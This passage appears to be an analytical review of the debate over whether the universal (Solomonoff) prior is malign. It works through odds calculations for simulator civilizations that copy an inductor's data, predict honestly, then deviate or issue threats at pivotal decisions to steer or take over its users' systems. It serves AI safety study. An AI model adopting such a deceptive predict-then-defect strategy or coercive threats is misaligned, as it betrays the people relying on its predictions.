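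The second comment is more relevant to identifying x. Someone had suggested that the simulators' uncertainty carries no physical penalty, because the simulations all take place in branches with a lot of weight. dxu pointed out that most of the histories the simulators consider possible would then not exist anywhere in the multiverse. If no simulator has run the inductor's exact environment, the inductor can conclude that it is not in a simulation. dxu acknowledged that this depends on an ideal inductor, which, unlike real reasoners, can tell a perfect simulation from a very good one.

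dxu describes the situation in the bottom rows of the table, where the civilization has written only a few of the possible versions. But if simulators in a quantum multiverse let quantum events decide each uncertain detail of the simulated history, every version exists in some branch, with weight in proportion to its probability. (Again, this step is not in the comments.) Each version then has far less weight, so the suggestion that the uncertainty carries no physical penalty is wrong. The honest hypothesis has the same penalty, so the two cancel.

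### Whether a civilization can simulate a user of the universal prior

In 2024 nostalgebraist raised a different objection, which applies even if no chance is involved. The universal prior is uncomputable, and the civilization lives inside a program, so it can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who does. Any universe in its search that contains people using the real prior is also uncomputable, so the people in the universes it can run must be using some approximation.

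According to nostalgebraist, the civilization can affect the universal prior but can't work out which effects it would like to have. It can work out what it wants from the approximation, but nobody has shown that it can affect the approximation.

One reason to doubt that the civilization can do this is that the simulations would be nested. The approximation is vulnerable only if it runs the civilization's own program among the others. The civilization is then simulating a universe with a computer that simulates the civilization, which is simulating that universe, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, because simulating irrelevant galaxies and running other programs uses up steps. By the time the civilization's simulation shows the computer reading from an output channel, the moment being read is in the civilization's distant past, so it is too late to write anything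 there.

The other reason is that people who need a practical predictor want answers soon. They would choose one that favours fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow.

One commenter replied that influencing a process often takes much less computation than running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. The commenter also defended using an idealized model, arguing that theorists regularly work out an ideal case and then correct for the main differences from reality.

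Nostalgebraist answered that this works only if small differences have small effects. In some physics problems they don't. For example, a model of air flow that leaves out the thin boundary layer around a wing gets the large-scale behaviour wrong. Here, each approximation of the universal prior contains programs that use a coarser approximation, which in turn contains programs that use an even coarser one. Nostalgebraist didn't know how such a series would behave, but thought the idealized model had removed the question.

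The commenter's best counterexample was chess software. A program choosing a move has to account for an opponent who is considering the program's replies, and so on. It can play quite well if it treats moves at the deeper levels as random.

The commenter also mentioned reflective oracles, which Christiano has worked on. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When a program tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle stays consistent by answering at random. Someone else therefore suspected that a civilization using one to plan its message could send only noise. The reply was that this depends on the situation. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with the oracle, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Neither person had a formal model of the problem, though both wanted one.

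Some defenders of the argument don't think it depends much on the universal prior. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) claims that the part about Solomonoff induction isn't particularly important and that a more general argument can replace it. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* similarly thought the attack should work on any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can estimate what civilizations in other universes are like. The reviewer conceded that Solomonoff induction can't exist in the universes it can learn, and that it is still unclear how to deal with this.

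In the general version, the reasoner already has x, so no hypothesis has to output it from scratch. The reasoner estimates how likely simulators would have been to produce something like x, and compares this with the probability that an unsimulated world would. The penalty for identifying the data therefore remains, but as part of an estimate instead of the length of a program.

### Data from before and after the first prediction

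Nostalgebraist's objection to identifying x is weaker if people recorded all of x before they used the inductor. In Christiano's example, they collect the camera's bits first and then condition the universal prior on them. The inductor's predictions can't have affected those bits, so a civilization can reproduce them without computing the universal prior, by simulating ordinary physics up to the first prediction.

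A commenter on the objection imagined a universe that would fit this description. It is an ordinary computable universe until an app appears on somebody's phone that takes any file and returns the next bit according to the file's shortest description. A civilization could compute everything that happens there before the app appears, but it couldn't predict the app from the ordinary physics, so it would have to guess that the app was coming. It would also have to decide what to write after x, which nostalgebraist thought would be much harder than finding an output channel, because it means forecasting a world that the simulation hasn't reached.

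Once people have acted on some of the inductor's predictions and fed the results back in, the later part of x depends on those predictions, so the civilization has to know them too. For example, people might have used the inductor for a year, and moved the camera and spent money because of what it predicted.

Most of the inductor's predictions may be easy to guess. Before any deviation, the hypotheses with nearly all the weight usually agree about the next bit, so a civilization that has simulated the physics also knows roughly what the inductor will predict. But small errors add up. As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from the debate, suppose the civilization guesses each prediction correctly with 99% probability. It then loses about 0.0145 bits per prediction. Over 1,000 predictions that comes to 14.5 bits, and over a million to 14,500, which is far more than the lead in any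 of the examples so far.

But the honest hypothesis has the same problem. If x depends on the output of an uncomputable inductor, no program simulates the true physics exactly, and H no longer has a clear meaning. Even the best honest program has to guess what the inductor predicted. The malign hypothesis is at a disadvantage only to the extent that its guesses are worse.

If the inductor is a computable approximation, an honest program can simulate the computer it runs on. A civilization can try to do the same, but it may face the nested simulations that nostalgebraist describes. Suppose the approximation runs each program for at most T steps. A program that simulates the whole approximation, including all the programs it runs, needs more than T steps, so the approximation cuts it off. A civilization inside such a program would have to predict the inductor by reasoning about it instead of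 simulating it. It wouldn't have to predict the inductor for data from before the inductor's first prediction.

### Guessing the data or keeping the records

An exact simulation may not be the easiest way to get the prefix x. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), Jessica Taylor supposes that alien civilizations come up with plausible values for x instead. The aliens then build their own inductors and feed them the guess, followed by bits that would let the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' inductor predicted those bits.

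Taylor was discussing a naturalized inductor, which assumes it is one of the physical inductors in the world and predicts what they are likely to see next. If the aliens are good at guessing the prefix, most of the inductors that receive it belong to aliens. The humans' inductor will then predict the continuation the aliens chose. In another version, the aliens use real planets instead of simulations. They turn some of their galaxies into "zoos" where life can develop as it did on Earth, and use nanobots to influence what a person in a sealed room concludes.

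The civilization's guesses must match the data exactly, because conditioning discards everything else. A realistic video of a street is useless if it shows the wrong street or the wrong morning. The penalty for guessing is the number of bits the civilization's model of such videos needs to encode x, minus the number the true physics needs. (This follows from the odds formula and isn't in Taylor's post.) A model that assigns 99% probability to each correct bit loses about 14,500 bits on a million-bit record, if the true physics determines the record completely.

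If the details come from chance, no hypothesis can do better than guess, so a good statistical model loses little compared with an exact simulation. But if they follow from the starting conditions by a long calculation, the honest hypothesis produces them without guessing, while a statistical model loses probability with each guess. The same applies to the zoos, because a zoo planet produces its own history, which matches ours only if everything that affects the sensor happens to turn out the same way.

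A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested a way to get the data without simulating or guessing. The bits exist where they originated, where somebody feeds them to the inductor, and wherever Adversaria fakes them. If Predictoria later becomes an Adversaria, its descendants could reuse the stored records of what the inductor received.

These records already contain the result of every chance event, so a later civilization doesn't need coins. It also doesn't need to search, since it knows which inductor its ancestors built. But its program begins with the same laws and starting conditions as the honest one, so it can win only if its output channel is easier to specify than the original sensor. These comparisons go beyond the comment, which only raises the possibility. The records also have to survive until somebody wants to use them. Wyeth credits Abram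 Demski, another participant in these discussions, with noticing that a pointer to a very late time in Adversaria may be too complicated. The same could be true of a late time in our universe.

### Precise histories and limits on running time

Although the universal prior doesn't penalize computation, the civilization may be reluctant to spend resources on it that could go to other things it values. Xu answers that the resources required are roughly fixed, while there are many universes to influence, and that some civilizations will have far more computing power than others. He sees a possible problem if people's use of the prior is very sensitive to precise historical data, because approximate simulations would then be useless and exact ones would take a lot of computation.

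Xu also considers using the difficulty of simulating precise histories as a defence. People could make their choice of programming language for the prior depend on very precise historical data. A civilization without the resources to simulate that history wouldn't know whether the language gives its own universe a short description. This assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate, which Xu notes may not be true in every universe. The defence also gives no protection against a civilization that has already produced x by exact simulation, since it could see in that simulation which language people chose.

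A more direct defence is to penalize running time. The speed prior, in the form Xu describes, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time halves the program's weight. The malign program has to keep running while life evolves, a civilization takes over its universe and understands its physics, and the simulations finish. Xu thinks this could let other programs outweigh it, unless some universe produces very fast civilizations.

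In the earlier example, with 400 bits for our universe and a malign lead of 380, an exhaustive search would take about 2^400 times as long as simulating our universe alone. The speed prior would penalize this by a further 400 bits, turning the lead into a deficit of 20. But a civilization with a source of random bits can avoid the search by drawing one universe at random, with probability 2^−K as before, and simulating only that one. The aim share already accounts for the low probability of drawing ours, so it adds no time penalty. A logarithmic penalty on time therefore hurts the malign hypothesis less than the exhaustive search suggests. This calculation is also not from the debate, and it ignores the time the civilization takes to develop.

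A strict time limit has more effect. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a commenter proposed a uniform prior over all programs of a fixed length that finish within T steps. Under a version of the usual guarantee, this inductor's prediction errors exceed those of any efficient predictor within the limits by no more than the length of that predictor's shortest description. Another commenter objected that a time limit would usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it is so inefficient. The inductor would instead find a fast program that happens to work, possibly another inductor with its own goals, which could save its few errors for when they serve those goals.

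With a limit like this, neither the honest hypothesis nor the civilization can simulate our universe in full. Taylor still didn't expect a speed prior to solve the problem, because a hypothesis can reason abstractly about how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo without representing a universe with aliens in it, and such reasoning can be both compact and fast. A commenter didn't see how this would work, since the abstract reasoner seemed to need to simulate the aliens anyway to know what they would output.

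For most of x, before the deviation, the aliens want the same bits that the real sensor records, so the reasoner can predict those bits with whatever fast methods an honest predictor would use. It needs to work out only when the aliens would deviate, and the commenter's doubt about that is reasonable. However, a program that combines a fast predictor with some reasoning about aliens is longer than the fast predictor alone. The malign hypothesis then loses the advantage it got from a simple universe, and it would need some other advantage to win.

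## Aiming only at predictions worth influencing

A civilization that can simulate other universes could imitate any sensor in any of them, so it has to choose which to imitate. It would gain nothing by sampling data histories from the universal prior itself, although it could do this without computing the prior's probabilities. It would only need to write a random program by tossing coins, run it, and copy the output.

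### Sampling from the prior itself

Suppose the physics is deterministic, and leave the civilizations out of the prior for a moment, so that nearly all the weight on x comes from the honest hypothesis. A civilization that samples from the prior then picks x with a probability of about 2^−H, so this is its aim share. The odds formula gives

odds = 2^(H−L) × c × 2^−H = c × 2^−L

The civilization starts with a lead of H − L bits and then loses H bits, which leaves it L bits behind even if it always succeeds. In the small example with H = 10, L = 4 and c = 1/2, the honest hypothesis leads by 32 to 1. More data can't change this, because the malign program imitates the whole prior and so has the same small fraction of the honest weight on every history.

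*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes a similar point with a no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a single best method for every problem. No method predicts better than the universal prior across all possible strings, so no civilization can predict well everywhere. Xu answers that a civilization doesn't want to predict well everywhere, and can give up accuracy in universes it doesn't care about, such as those without life, to gain accuracy in the ones it does.

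Suppose it keeps only some histories, which together have a share s of the prior's weight, and samples from these in proportion to their weight. Each history on the list becomes 1/s times as likely as before, so

odds = c × 2^−L / s

Narrowing the list saves log₂(1/s) bits, and the malign hypothesis wins if that exceeds L + log₂(1/c). (This formula isn't from the debate, but it follows from the earlier one.) In the small example, keeping 1/32 of the prior gives even odds, and keeping 1/256 puts the malign hypothesis ahead by 8 to 1.

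### Shortening the list

Much of the prior's weight is on data that nobody would want to influence. Wyeth, using an example from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, says the observations might come from inside a star or a random dust cloud. A civilization can ignore such places and consider only inhabited worlds.

No one in the debate gives a figure for how many bits this step saves, but a rough calculation suggests that the saving could be large. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so specifying one cubic metre takes about 268 bits. Specifying one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. Suppose that some inductor's data starts at a million of these places and times, a number made up for illustration. Choosing one of the million takes 20 bits instead of 327, a saving of 307 bits. This saving comes from excluding both uninhabited worlds and the places on inhabited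 worlds that don't feed an inductor.

That further step is to keep only people who use universal induction. Given nostalgebraist's objection that nobody in a computable universe can use the real prior, the list can contain only users of approximations. It may also be short because people avoid the prior. Xu points out that if people everywhere conclude that the prior is dangerous, nobody will use it, and no civilization will have a reason to influence it. This fails if some people don't notice the danger, or have so much computing power that they start making decisions with a close approximation as soon as somebody discovers the prior. Everyone else's caution would make those people worse off in one respect, because a shorter list gives each target a larger aim share, but it would also give a civilization less reason to make the attempt.

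The civilization can then exclude decisions that don't matter. Xu estimates that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which saves about 10 bits, and he calls this estimate conservative. Christiano's figure of one string in a quadrillion saves about 50 bits, but he meant it only as an illustration. It also covers more than Xu's figure, because Xu starts from decisions that people already use the prior to make.

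In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi makes the same argument by counting simulations. Humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether to go to war with an alien civilization or accept its demands. The oracle reasons that such moments are rare in real history and take little computing power to simulate, so there could be millions of simulated ones for every real one. A ratio of a million to one is about 20 bits. The simulators get this ratio by using their computing power only on pivotal moments.

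On this view, the probability of being in a simulation depends on what one is doing. Matolcsi thinks he is probably in a small simulation while he writes about simulations, a subject he expects simulators to find interesting. He would put that probability below 50% if he were on the beach. Civilizations that want influence should likewise be less of a threat to an inductor that predicts something dull. Xu suggests that other civilizations might simply enjoy predicting well and do so for unimportant decisions too, but he isn't sure that this would be malign.

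Matolcsi also points out that people can weight by importance themselves. A decision in the real world may affect much of a universe, while the same decision in a low-compute simulation affects very little. If the people in his story had asked the oracle for expected values instead of probabilities, the millions of simulations would have counted for much less.

### Priors that favour the civilization's own universe

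The remaining step depends on the choice of programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists this dependence and uncomputability as two well-known problems with the method. A civilization can exploit the dependence by targeting only inductors whose language gives the civilization's universe a short description.

Xu uses the Game of Life to show how much the choice of language can matter. The shortest known programs for it take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. A civilization living in the Game of Life would be at a 26-byte (208-bit) disadvantage with an inductor that uses the 32-byte language instead of the 6-byte one. It would have almost no influence over that inductor, so it loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language, so targeting only those saves 20 to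 30 bits.

Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update, and often include the restriction to important decisions in it. Xu uses the 6-byte program in his estimate of L and also counts the 20 to 30 bits saved. He can do both without double counting because the program is short only in the languages that the civilization aims at, and the saving comes from not aiming at the others. But a particular civilization is a threat only to inductors that use one of the languages it aims at. Xu's argument needs just one such civilization for each inductor, and it can be a different one for different inductors.

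Xu uses this to answer the objection that civilizations with opposing goals would cancel each other out. If they favour different languages and care about different decisions, few will aim at the same decision. Even if a hundred equally strong civilizations did, each could try with a probability of 1%. He thinks that could still be worthwhile if the resources at stake are large enough.

A standard reply to the language problem, which Neth also mentions, is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. But this convergence doesn't remove the civilization's advantage before the malign hypothesis deviates from the honest one. Data favour one hypothesis over another only if the two predict the data differently, and once the history has singled out the inductor, the malign and honest hypotheses make the same predictions until the deviation.

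### Comparing the savings with the size of a civilization

Xu's two figures together imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits. He estimates that a civilization's program is 10 to 1,000 bytes long, or 80 to 8,000 bits. The table compares the saving with the program's length, using both Xu's and Christiano's estimates, on the assumption that every attempt succeeds.

| Estimate of L | Bits | Malign lead if narrowing saves 30 bits | Malign lead if it saves 40 bits |
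|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, one in a million | 20 | +10 | +20 |
| Christiano, one in a billion | 30 | 0 | +10 |
| Xu, low end | 80 | −50 | −40 |
| Xu, total for the Game of Life | 128 | −98 | −88 |
| Xu, high end | 8,000 | −7,970 | −7,960 |

Xu's numbers therefore don't support his conclusion that civilizations quite likely control a non-trivial part of the prior. Even in their best case, the civilizations are 40 bits short, which gives odds of about one in a trillion. With his Game of Life estimate and a saving of 40 bits, the odds are about one in 3 × 10^26.

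Both estimates use the figures of a million and a billion, Christiano's for the civilizations' share of the prior among programs that do something interesting, and Xu's for the share of universes with a suitable language. Christiano's civilizations take so few bits to specify that a saving of 30 to 40 bits is enough. If his 50 bits for importance replace Xu's 10, the total saving is 70 to 80 bits, which is at best enough for the smallest of Xu's civilizations to tie.

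However, Xu's figures start from a list of inductors, so they leave out the bits the civilization saves by ignoring stars, dust clouds and everybody who doesn't use the prior. The 307 bits in the rough calculation would be more than enough for a 128-bit civilization but far too few for one of 8,000 bits.

### A megabyte of observations

Xu has a different reason for thinking that a civilization's size isn't a problem. Before an important decision, the inductor's observations will show that people are using the prior, that the decision matters, and which language they chose. He estimates that this amounts to at least a megabyte of raw information, though he admits that the reasoning may be backwards. On his account, only programs of at least a million bytes are left after conditioning. A civilization takes up at most 1,000 of these bytes, which leaves plenty of room for details that would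 make it care about this decision.

But a short program can output a megabyte of data, such as the first million digits of pi. If the physics is deterministic, the honest hypothesis outputs the whole record with a program of H bits, however long the record is. It survives conditioning even if H is only 1,000 bits, and a malign program with a million extra bytes of detail would have negligible weight by comparison.

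Some records, such as a megabyte of quantum noise, need a long program, but the noise adds the same number of bits to the honest hypothesis as to the malign one.

Narrowing can save at most H bits, however much data there is. The history x is on the civilization's list with a weight of 2^−H, so the list's share of the prior is at least 2^−H. The same limit applies to every other inductor on the list, so the saving can't exceed the length of the shortest honest program for any of them. Narrowing could save a megabyte only if every one of those programs were at least a megabyte long.

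Xu may mean that even the shortest description of our situation takes a megabyte. If so, H is at least 8 million bits, and the civilization could save far more than the 8,000 bits it needs. But this is a claim about the honest hypothesis, and the size of the record is not evidence for it. Christiano expected H to be much smaller than the data would be after compression with existing software.

The earlier example of a civilization that searches all universes better shows where a large saving would come from. The honest program took 1,000 bits, 600 of them for the pointer to the camera. The civilization chose our universe with probability 2^−400 and then one of the million inductors in it, so its aim share was 2^−420. Sampling from the prior would have given 2^−1000. The civilization saved 580 bits by replacing the 600-bit pointer with a 20-bit choice. The saving would have been the same for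 a kilobyte of data or a terabyte.

### The best predictor on average

Christiano gave an argument for the malign side that uses none of these estimates. Let q be the distribution of the strings given to the universal prior wherever in the multiverse somebody uses it to make an important decision, weighted by importance. The civilizations try to sample from q, and no other distribution can have a better log score averaged over all those places. He concluded that the civilizations' share of the prior can only grow on average as the data come in.

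The mathematics is right. The average of log₂(q(x)/r(x)) over strings drawn from q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For any rival distribution r, it is never negative and can't fall as the strings get longer. For example, suppose four inductors have different data, and the rival hypothesis treats them as equally likely.

| Inductor | Probability under q | Probability under the rival | Gain for q in bits |
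|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/4 | −1 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/4 | −1 |

The average gain, weighted by q, is a quarter of a bit. But q does worse than the rival at C and D, and the people using those inductors don't care how well q predicts for A.

The honest hypothesis for C is a more extreme case. It assigns probability 1 to C's data and 0 to everything else. Its average score across the four inductors is minus infinity, yet at C it beats q by 3 bits. While C's inductor collects the data that distinguish it from the others, the odds of the malign hypothesis against this honest one fall by a factor of eight, then stay the same until the deviation. The civilizations' share of the total can still grow during this time, because the data also eliminate many short programs that were wrong.

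So Christiano's argument doesn't show that q overtakes the honest hypothesis at our inductor, but it does give a result for all the honest hypotheses together. If the honest programs for the inductors on the list have a total weight of s, a civilization that samples from q saves at least log₂(1/s) bits on average. This bound also follows from the mathematics and isn't in the debate. The saving at an individual inductor can be much smaller. Suppose an inductor's honest program is 500 bits long, and the civilization considers that inductor so unimportant that it gets only 2^−450 of the attempts. The civilization then saves 50 bits there, so it loses if it takes 128 bits to specify.

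Someone who knows only that they are using the prior for an important decision might reasonably treat their inductor as a random draw from q, in which case they should expect the average. An inductor that is easy to locate and has little at stake is safer than average.

Cohen accepted the growth claim only for civilizations that control their world's entire output and deliberately make it resemble a sample from q. He thought these civilizations had very little weight to begin with. In the odds formula, his objection concerns the success factor c, which choosing better targets can't improve.

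### Whether important strings are already simple

One critic doubted that narrowing the list could save much. The argument relies on strings that are far more useful to predict than their complexity would suggest. But a description of the circumstances that make a string so useful should itself specify the string, without a civilization that decides whether to tell the truth about it.

Christiano asked how many bits it would take to specify that people use the universal prior to make very important predictions about a string. The description would have to refer to whichever prior the people in that world use, because spelling one out would take too many bits. He thought it relatively unlikely that this would take fewer bits than specifying some feature of a universe that its inhabitants can control, but he agreed that everything depends on such constants. A program that selected important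 strings by a rule of this kind would make the anthropic update without a civilization.

The critic then clarified that they had instead meant that a process that takes many bits to specify occurs correspondingly rarely, so predicting it is less useful. On this view, an important string must come from a simple process.

Christiano disagreed, replying that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth but is more important, and that this alone gives an advantage of about the logarithm of a quadrillion. A quadrillion equal patches of the Earth's surface would each cover about half a square metre. The prior gives the patch with the robot no more weight than a patch of desert. A civilization can ignore the desert, so it needs about 50 fewer bits to specify the robot's patch.

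He seems right about this version of the objection. It would work if the stakes of a prediction roughly followed the prior weight of the thing predicted, but on a single planet they clearly don't. The original version is harder to dismiss, since "the camera that somebody is using to make a big decision" is a short description in English, though it may not be short as a program.

### Why Wyeth changed his mind

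Wyeth once thought that the anthropic considerations didn't apply at all. In a comment under Matolcsi's post, he called the arguments too informal and said that it is very easy to miscalculate complexities by intuition. He later wrote in the same thread that he had changed his mind at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, after conversations with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and particularly Sam Eisenstat.

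He originally objected that Adversaria, the universe that runs the simulations, also needs a pointer to our planet, and he still thinks it does. But he had missed that the simulators in Adversaria would only care to influence decision makers. Their pointer therefore only has to pick out our planet from those with life, which saves most of the bits needed to specify ours. The honest hypothesis has to pick it out from all possible locations. Even if an inhabited planet is simpler to specify than an arbitrary one, the honest program still needs bits to put the sensor on a robot or connect it to a brain.

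The universal prior gives no extra weight to places that contain a predictor, even though we know our data come from such a place, because anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. Wyeth considers this a mistake that a civilization might exploit. He compares the malign-prior argument to an argument for God, in which you were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. He used to believe that universal induction would reject this argument by Occam's razor. He now thinks it gives the argument more weight than we might, because it treats the data's coming from inside a robot as an unlikely fact that needs explaining.

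The reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrated the same idea with a story. Seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world, and it wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The hypothesis that it is in a simulation doesn't explain the laws of that world particularly well, but it does explain why the being has this point of view, since simulators would focus on it. In the reviewer's terms, the malign hypothesis needs fewer bits for its bridge rule, the part that connects a physical world to somebody's observations.

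The reviewer expects this to make the malign hypotheses astronomically more likely for an AI that reasons this way. Another commenter found it hard to imagine believing any argument of this kind with more than 95% confidence, because one should also doubt whether this way of thinking is right. The reviewer attributed this doubt to not knowing what civilizations in other universes are like, and asked the commenter to imagine that such knowledge explained the precise values of some physical constants that nothing else could explain.

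Wyeth expects a much smaller advantage. He isn't sure whether specifying that the sensor belongs to an intelligent being takes more bits than specifying Adversaria's physics, but he argues that it can't take many more. Intelligent life spreads through all of Adversaria, so a program that contains its physics needs only a few extra bits to describe intelligence. That description then makes our planet easy to find. The malign hypothesis can therefore shorten the pointer by only a few more bits than it uses to specify the physics.

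He also lists conditions that would reduce even this. Adversaria's inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. Predictoria, the universe with the inductor, should also be simple, because otherwise Adversaria has to run far more simulations to include it. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, although he no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument.

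## Matching new data and choosing when to deviate

An inductor's camera keeps recording, and every new bit is added to the history x. The civilization has to keep supplying the true continuation for as long as it wants to keep its weight, and it has to choose a prediction at which to deviate.

A civilization that found x by simulating our physics can match new data by continuing the simulation and treating later chance events as it did the earlier ones. This doesn't change the odds between the malign and honest hypotheses, but choosing when to stop matching does lower the malign hypothesis's odds.

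### Whether a switch makes the program longer

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu discusses an objection titled "Malign implies complex". The objection is that a predictor that gets the first N bits right and then turns malign must be strictly more complicated than one that stays right, so the predictors that stay right should outweigh the malign ones.

This is correct for a switch written explicitly into the program. Suppose the data are an endless run of 1s. A program that prints 1s except for a 0 at position n has to contain n, which takes K(n) bits. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) showed that the universal prior's probability for a 0 at that point is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n. It is higher if n has a short description, so a 0 is more probable at position 2^20 than at a random position of about the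 same size. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a 0 after 1,000,000 ones with a 0 after 982,093 ones. The first is more likely, but both probabilities are almost negligible.

Xu replies that a malign program needs no extra code for the switch. The simulated civilization has its own reasons to predict well first and exploit its position later, and the simulation produces those reasons along with the civilization, so they add no length to the program. If a short program contains a civilization that will deviate at some point, a program in which the same civilization never deviates is longer, because it needs an extra instruction to prevent the deviation.

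The honest and malign hypotheses simulate different universes, so the objection is wrong to treat the malign one as a copy of the honest one plus a switch. Part of the objection still holds, though, because the people using the inductor care about one particular prediction, and the civilization's goals may lead it to deviate at a different one.

### Spreading the attempts over many moments

Suppose the civilization has settled on one inductor, and people will use it for T decisions worth influencing. At each decision, only the part of the malign weight that deviates there can do any harm. The part that deviates at a later decision predicts the true bit, so it supports the honest hypothesis until then. If the civilization divides its attempts equally among the decisions, each gets 1/T of the malign weight, a penalty of log₂ T bits. Specifying the decision in the program would also take log₂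 T bits.

This penalty may already be part of the aim share. If the civilization's list of targets consists of decisions, choosing a target also determines when to deviate. If it consists of inductors, the log₂ T bits are added to the aim share.

Every decision that passes without a deviation removes its share. Let the malign hypothesis start with odds of R to 1. After k uneventful decisions, its odds have fallen to R(1 − k/T), and the probability that the inductor gives to a deviation at the next one is

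R / (R(T − k) + T)

The table shows a lead of 1,000 to 1 spread over ten decisions. (The formula and the figures follow from conditioning and aren't from the debate.)

| Decision | Malign odds just before it | Probability of a deviation at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 to 1 | 10% |
| 6th | 500 to 1 | 20% |
| 9th | 200 to 1 | 50% |
| 10th | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The civilization gets nearly full control of the tenth decision, because the remaining malign weight has no other decision left at which to deviate. With a thousand decisions, the probability of a deviation starts at 0.1% and reaches only 50% at the last one. With a million, it never gets above 0.1%. So if T is larger than R, the malign hypothesis can't dominate the prediction at any decision.

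Nothing forces the civilization to spread its attempts equally, though. It could also put everything on one decision and give up the rest.

### Pivotal moments

Wyeth makes a related argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. A complete theory of a simulated Predictoria must specify both where the simulation is and when Adversaria intervenes. He suggests treating all the possible times as a single hypothesis, with fixed physics and an unknown time of intervention.

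According to Wyeth, pivotal moments have short descriptions. There are at most about 2^k descriptions of k bits, so only a limited number of moments can have short ones, and pivotal moments must become rarer as the history gets longer. Predictoria should then eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation where someone intervenes. Wyeth considers this fairly clear-cut, but he doesn't think it answers the malign-prior argument. Description lengths grow very slowly, so fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, particularly around important moments.

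Thirty bits are enough to give every second in 34 years its own name, and forty bits are enough for about 35,000 years. If Adversaria intervened only at seconds with names of 20 bits or fewer, it would still have about a million to choose from. So the counting argument hardly restricts a civilization over a human lifetime.

Wyeth mentions that one could define pivotal moments as those with short descriptions, but he uses the term only for those that Adversaria also cares about. Such a moment may have a complicated date but still be easy to describe by what happens in it, such as the first time anyone asks the inductor about a war. The counting limit applies to these descriptions too, so he doesn't need the moments to have simple dates.

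### Restarting the simulations

Wyeth was responding to Wei Dai, who had described how the simulators could keep their simulations from losing weight. Some time after an intervention, they stop the simulation and reuse its computers for a new one that starts from the history without the intervention. Dai concluded that the simulations' combined weight doesn't decrease relative to the real Predictoria, however many uneventful observations Predictoria makes. On this view, Predictoria should constantly expect departures from its normal physics, perhaps in many directions because there are many simulators. Dai thought Predictoria would have good reason to work out how these departures are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel out.

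This doesn't seem right, because a restart, like an extra copy, produces a new simulation but no new weight. The programs that point to that simulation were in the prior from the beginning. When the first intervention fails to happen, conditioning removes the programs that predicted it, and none of their weight goes to the programs for later simulations. If the true physics is deterministic, the honest hypothesis loses no weight, so the odds of the malign hypothesis against the honest one must fall.

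The simulators can make the remaining malign weight fall slowly. Suppose the first round of simulations has 1/2 of the malign weight, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the k-th 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the shares of an endless series of rounds add up to 1. After k rounds without a deviation, 1/(k + 1) of the weight remains. The loss is about 10 bits after a thousand rounds and 20 bits after a million, so a civilization that started with a lead of 100 bits would still be well ahead. But at the thousandth round, only about one part in a thousand of the remaining malign weight deviates. Predictoria would therefore have reason to expect a deviation eventually, but very little reason to expect it on any given day.

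Threats may work better than restarts. In the discussion under his post, Wyeth said that an inductor learns something when a promised reward fails to arrive. A threat can stay credible for longer, because the simulators may only have to carry it out if somebody disobeys. A malign hypothesis could predict normal physics if people do what the civilization wants and a disaster if they don't. As long as people obey, it never gets an observed bit wrong, so it keeps its weight indefinitely. Another commenter made a similar point about false predictions for options that nobody is likely to choose.

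### The limit on total error

There is a limit on how much a malign hypothesis can mislead an inductor whose mistakes do show up in the data. Ray Solomonoff proved the general version in 1978. In the form that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives, μ is the true probability distribution, which has to be computable, and M is the universal prior:

expected sum over all t of (M(next bit) − μ(next bit))² < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

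Both probabilities are conditional on the history up to t. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ, ln 2 is about 0.69, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The sum is finite even though it runs over an infinite future.

If the true physics is deterministic, the limit is simpler:

sum over all t of (1 − M(true next bit)) ≤ H ln 2

The honest hypothesis always has a weight of 2^−H on the true data, so M(x) can never fall below 2^−H. M(x) starts at 1 or less, and each new bit multiplies it by the probability the inductor assigned to that bit. The product of these probabilities is therefore at least 2^−H, which limits the inductor's total loss on the true data to H bits. A true bit assigned a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the loss, and one assigned 1/1,000 adds about ten. Once the loss reaches H bits, the inductor can't make any more errors.

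If H is 1,000, the inductor can assign the wrong bit a probability of one half or more at most 1,000 times in total, so a civilization cannot mislead it forever.

Learning x uses up much of the allowance. Once the malign hypothesis leads by R to 1, the honest hypothesis has a probability of about 1/R, and the same proof then limits all future errors to log₂(1 + R) bits, which is roughly the civilization's lead measured in bits. The table shows how much error a civilization with a 30-bit lead could cause.

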